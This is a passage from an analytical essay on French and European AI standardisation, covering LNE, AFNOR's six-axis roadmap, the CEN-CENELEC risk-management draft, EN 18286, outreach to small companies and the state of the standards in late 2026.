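The two kinds of evidence therefore work best together. A customer who sees "certified by LNE" in a brochure should ask exactly what LNE certified. The certificate doesn't replace conformity assessment under the AI Act, because LNE wrote the requirements itself and they are not a harmonised standard.

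### LNE's role since PRISSMA

LNE's position has become more official. In its annual report for 2022, LNE announced that it had become a reference body in the European Testing and Experimentation Facilities, a network of sites where companies can try out AI products under realistic conditions. One of PRISSMA's aims had been to help France host such a facility for autonomous mobility. LNE and IRT SystemX now take part in CitCom.ai, the facility for AI in cities. In 2025, LNE also gained a seat in Inesia, which gives it a role in the state's evaluation work.

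CitCom.ai has also taken over some of PRISSMA's unfinished work. Université Gustave Eiffel had planned a platform at Satory called ImPACT 3D, which would connect a real automated Zoé on the track to a moving driving simulator. Gruyer and colleagues report that the platform was not working when PRISSMA ended, and that its development continues in CitCom.ai and another European project, Augmented CCAM.

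## AFNOR: the roadmap and the standards that followed

In May 2021 the French state asked AFNOR to create a "normative environment of trust" for certifying critical systems that use AI. According to ActuIA, the budget was 1.2 million euros, about 4% of the state's 30 million for Confiance.ai. Standards work costs the state little because the companies and laboratories that send experts to the committees generally pay for the experts' time. The money could cover coordination and publicity, but the outcome depended on how many organisations AFNOR could persuade to take part.

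A French company that wants to influence an AI standard joins AFNOR's commission on artificial intelligence, which decides the French position. French experts then argue for that position in JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and in SC 42, its counterpart at the international bodies ISO and IEC.

France was active in both international and European AI standardisation before the Grand Défi funded anything. Patrick Bezombes (2019) reports that he was already chairing the French committee, leading the French delegation to SC 42 and co-convening the CEN-CENELEC focus group on AI. So the programme doesn't account for all of France's later influence.

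### A roadmap with six axes

AFNOR consulted 260 French organisations in the summer of 2021 and built its roadmap on their answers. The roadmap was probably published in March 2022, since ActuIA reported its publication as recent news on 25 April 2022. Hub France IA dates it to March 2021, which is too early because AFNOR had neither the mandate nor the answers by then.

The roadmap has six axes:

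1. **Trust.** AFNOR picked six characteristics to standardise first: security, safety, explainability, robustness, transparency and fairness. Each was to get a definition, a description, technical requirements, and metrics with checks.
2. **Governance and management.** Poor data, poor design or poor qualification can each make an AI system dangerous, so companies would need one management system for quality and another for risk.
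3. **Oversight and reporting.** People must be able to take over when the AI leaves its normal operating range. Companies should report major incidents fast enough to stop them from spreading, and after an accident auditors should examine both the product and the standards behind it.
4. **Certification bodies.** These bodies would have to hire and train staff and acquire methods for assessing AI. They would check how a company develops its systems and also whether the products meet the requirements.
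5. **Digital tools.** AFNOR expected simulation to play a growing part in design, testing and audit. It wanted standards for qualifying simulations and for connecting them to each other and to digital twins, which are virtual copies of real objects.
6. **Access.** Standards should be easier to find and use, and AFNOR would open a consultation platform.

The metrics in the first axis were probably the hardest item on this list. Committees can agree on a definition of robustness fairly quickly, but a metric with a pass mark needs measurements that engineers trust, and Confiance.ai was still working on those in 2023. The fifth axis covered trust in simulators, a problem that PRISSMA also left open.

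### Risk management, from the roadmap to a European draft

In 2022 the roadmap's second axis relied on two international standards then in preparation, ISO 42001 on AI management systems and ISO 23894 on AI risk. In its account of the roadmap, ActuIA suggests they could become harmonised European standards.

The Commission's 2023 standardisation request listed risk management first among its ten subjects. JTC 21 wrote its own text on the subject, probably because the AI Act protects people from harm, while a company's management system also protects the company. *IA* (Fauroux, 2025), a presentation by an AFNOR regional delegate, lists damage to the organisation's image among the risks to assess under ISO 42001, alongside effects on individuals. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes risks to the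 organisation itself.

Suppose a company applies the draft to an AI system it sells for regulating the pressure in a town's gas network. The company lists the hazards, such as a faulty sensor that leads the system to raise the pressure too far, and considers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For each hazard, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then reduces the risk, perhaps with a mechanical valve that the AI can't override, and tests whether the measure works. Finally, it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Once the system is in service, the company collects information about its behavior and updates the analysis when something new turns up.

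The provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft doesn't specify an acceptable level. One provider might tolerate a dangerous surge every ten years and another every hundred, and both could follow the required process. PRISSMA's engineers had asked who should decide how much failure the public must accept. Under this draft, the provider decides first, taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art.

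A general standard can hardly set a single threshold, because it has to cover systems as different as recruitment software and gas networks. The draft allows for other standards or regulations that require specific methods for a given system. Any European standard that supplies the pass marks missing from PRISSMA will have to be written for a particular sector.

JTC 21 submitted the draft to its national members for comment in May 2026, after missing two deadlines. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission first set a deadline of April 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems, then extended it to August 2025.

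### What exists in late 2026

*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists the main AI standards as of July 2026. The table sorts some of them by the first five axes of AFNOR's roadmap.

| Axis | Published | In draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | International documents on neural-network robustness, explainability and transparency | European standards on transparency, bias and cybersecurity |
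| Governance and management | ISO/IEC 42001; EN 18286, on quality management | European standard on risk management; checklist of AI risks |
| Oversight and reporting | None listed | European standards on logging and human oversight; international standard on incident data |
| Certification bodies | ISO/IEC 42006, for auditors of AI management systems | European framework for conformity assessment |
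| Digital tools | None listed | International series on AI testing, but no title on simulation |

The standards match the roadmap reasonably well, but AFNOR can't claim credit for that, because the Commission and the international committees had their own reasons to work on the same subjects. The match is also only partial. For example, ISO/IEC 42006 covers bodies that audit a company's management system, but AFNOR had also wanted rules for bodies that assess products.

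Robustness was one of Confiance.ai's main subjects and is a separate item in the Commission's request, but none of the 17 European drafts that Portail Qualité lists has the word in its title. JTC 21 had 35 projects in progress, so one of the others may cover robustness, or it may be part of a broader document.

Only one of the European standards, EN 18286, has legal force so far. It sets out the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of providers, including governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. Before such a standard can give a presumption of conformity, the European Commission checks that it reflects the law, as its *General FAQ* explains. The Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to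 Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

This standard covers only one of the ten subjects in the request, and it concerns the provider's organisation. CEN-CENELEC's claim that it "changes everything" is therefore too strong. A company can now show that it manages quality in the approved way, but it still has no harmonised standard for showing that its system is accurate or robust. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models that Confiance.ai left aside. It refers their providers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

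In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules through an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gives the delay in finishing the standards as one reason. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU product law already covers.

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a catalogue entry for the draft on logging, gives 30 May 2027 as the forecast publication date. If the Commission then takes as long to cite the standard as it did for EN 18286, a little under three months, providers of Annex III systems will have just over three months to work with the cited standard before the rules apply, even under the new dates. The risk management draft relies on requirements in the logging draft, so a delay to the logging standard could affect both.

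CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip the final vote if the national members respond positively to the draft. JTC 21 then leaves the members' comments for the next version. This saves time, but companies may have to comply with a text that the committee already knows has faults, and adapt again when the corrected version appears.

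France's national strategy, *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026), sets a target of producing a strategic standard in less than twelve months by 2030. EN 18286, by comparison, took more than three years from the Commission's request. According to the strategy, a large share of the experts now active in standardisation are close to retirement, which could make the target harder to reach.

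### Reaching small companies

Very few start-ups took part in the standards committees, so in late 2021 AFNOR formed a partnership with the start-up association France Digitale and the SGPI. Maya Noël, France Digitale's managing director, told ActuIA that the new rules would add costs to some projects and that nobody should underestimate the burden on the smallest firms.

In October 2022, AFNOR and Hub France IA began a larger outreach project, which ran for 16 months with France Digitale's support. They wanted to explain standards to French AI companies and users, find out what these groups needed and recruit some of them to help write the standards.

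Two introductory conferences in the summer of 2022 had drawn 112 participants. The project itself began with a launch meeting of 46 people, and eight workshops brought the total to 251. The workshops covered subjects including risk, ethics, how law and standards fit together, and the environmental impact of AI. Workshop attendance ranged from 10, at a session on risk in banking, to 36. These totals count people once for each session they attended. France Digitale had counted 502 AI start-ups in France in 2021, and the workshops were also open to large companies and public bodies, so the project can have reached only a small part of its intended audience.

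The organisers rated the participants' "maturity" on each subject as low, medium or high. AI suppliers did well on bias, which they already dealt with because it affects how their models perform. Users did badly on training and responsibility. Hub France IA says users know too little about regulation and nothing about standards. It adds that they are at the end of the chain and don't need training in standards for designing AI. A personnel department indeed has no reason to study a standard on training data, but before it buys a recruitment tool it should know enough to ask whether the supplier follows one.

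These ratings come from group discussions, and nobody tested the participants. People who attend a workshop on AI standards are more interested in the subject than most, so awareness among other companies was probably lower still. Most of the discussions took place before June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, so participants were reacting to a text that later changed.

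Suppliers worried most about cost. They expected to need the standards in practice to show compliance with the Act, and thought small firms would find it hard to afford buying and applying them. Small companies also struggled to work out which documents applied to them. Hub France IA recommended a catalogue of AI risks, trust criteria with metrics a start-up can apply, and a guide linking each characteristic to the relevant standards.

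A guide would help companies find the right document, but AFNOR's sixth axis conflicts with the way standards bodies earn money. The national strategy acknowledges that the French system depends partly on selling standards and calls a change in this business model inevitable in the coming years, but it doesn't settle what should replace the income. Until something does, the companies with the least money will keep paying for standards they need to comply with the law.

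### Tracing the French contributions

Hub France IA reports that France was leading European work on two subjects, the characteristics of trustworthy AI and a catalogue of risks. JTC 21 has similar projects on both, a three-part "trustworthiness framework" and the checklist of AI risks, which are probably the same work or its successors. Hub France IA was AFNOR's partner in the outreach project, so this is the French side's account. JTC 21 had published neither text by July 2026. Denmark's standards body, not AFNOR, holds the committee's secretariat.

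In its national strategy, France also promises to lead the effort to build sustainability goals into international AI standards. AFNOR already has a French reference document on "frugal" AI, meaning AI that uses fewer resources. JTC 21 published a report on environmentally sustainable AI in 2025 and is drafting a standard on measuring environmental impact. French experts may well have contributed to both, though a shared interest in the subject doesn't prove it.

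The link with Confiance.ai is harder to assess. The two pillars were supposed to derive the standards roadmap from the research roadmap. On 10 March 2022, during France's presidency of the EU, AFNOR, Confiance.ai and the European data association BDVA held a conference on AI leadership, which included a discussion of how voluntary standards could build confidence in AI and support the coming regulation (CEN-CENELEC, 2022). The conference shows that the organisers were in contact at about the time the standards roadmap appeared, but it doesn't establish that a committee adopted any of Confiance.ai's methods.

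Robustness and explainability appear both in AFNOR's first axis and among Confiance.ai's six main attributes. This overlap doesn't show that either team took the terms from the other, because many people were already using them by 2022.

It remains uncertain whether any of Confiance.ai's methods reached a standard. The published texts offer little help, because European standards don't name their drafters. The risk management draft credits JTC 21 as a whole, and many of its definitions come from the AI Act or older international standards. If an engineer from Thales or Airbus had brought the committee a paragraph from Confiance.ai's guidelines, readers could recognise it only from a citation or its wording. Some informal influence is likely, because the companies in the consortium had good reasons to send experts to AFNOR's commission.

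In 2022, Confiance.ai worked with the German electrical engineering association VDE on a label for trustworthy AI. A label can show buyers that a product meets certain criteria, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The project could have had a wider effect if the partners had taken their criteria to JTC 21, where France and Germany both have a vote, but whether they did is also unclear.

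LNE has a more direct route through its seat on AFNOR's AI commission, where it can comment on drafts and help settle the French position. Its experience of certifying AI processes is relevant to the axis on certification bodies. The seat alone doesn't show which proposals LNE made or whether JTC 21 accepted them.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).
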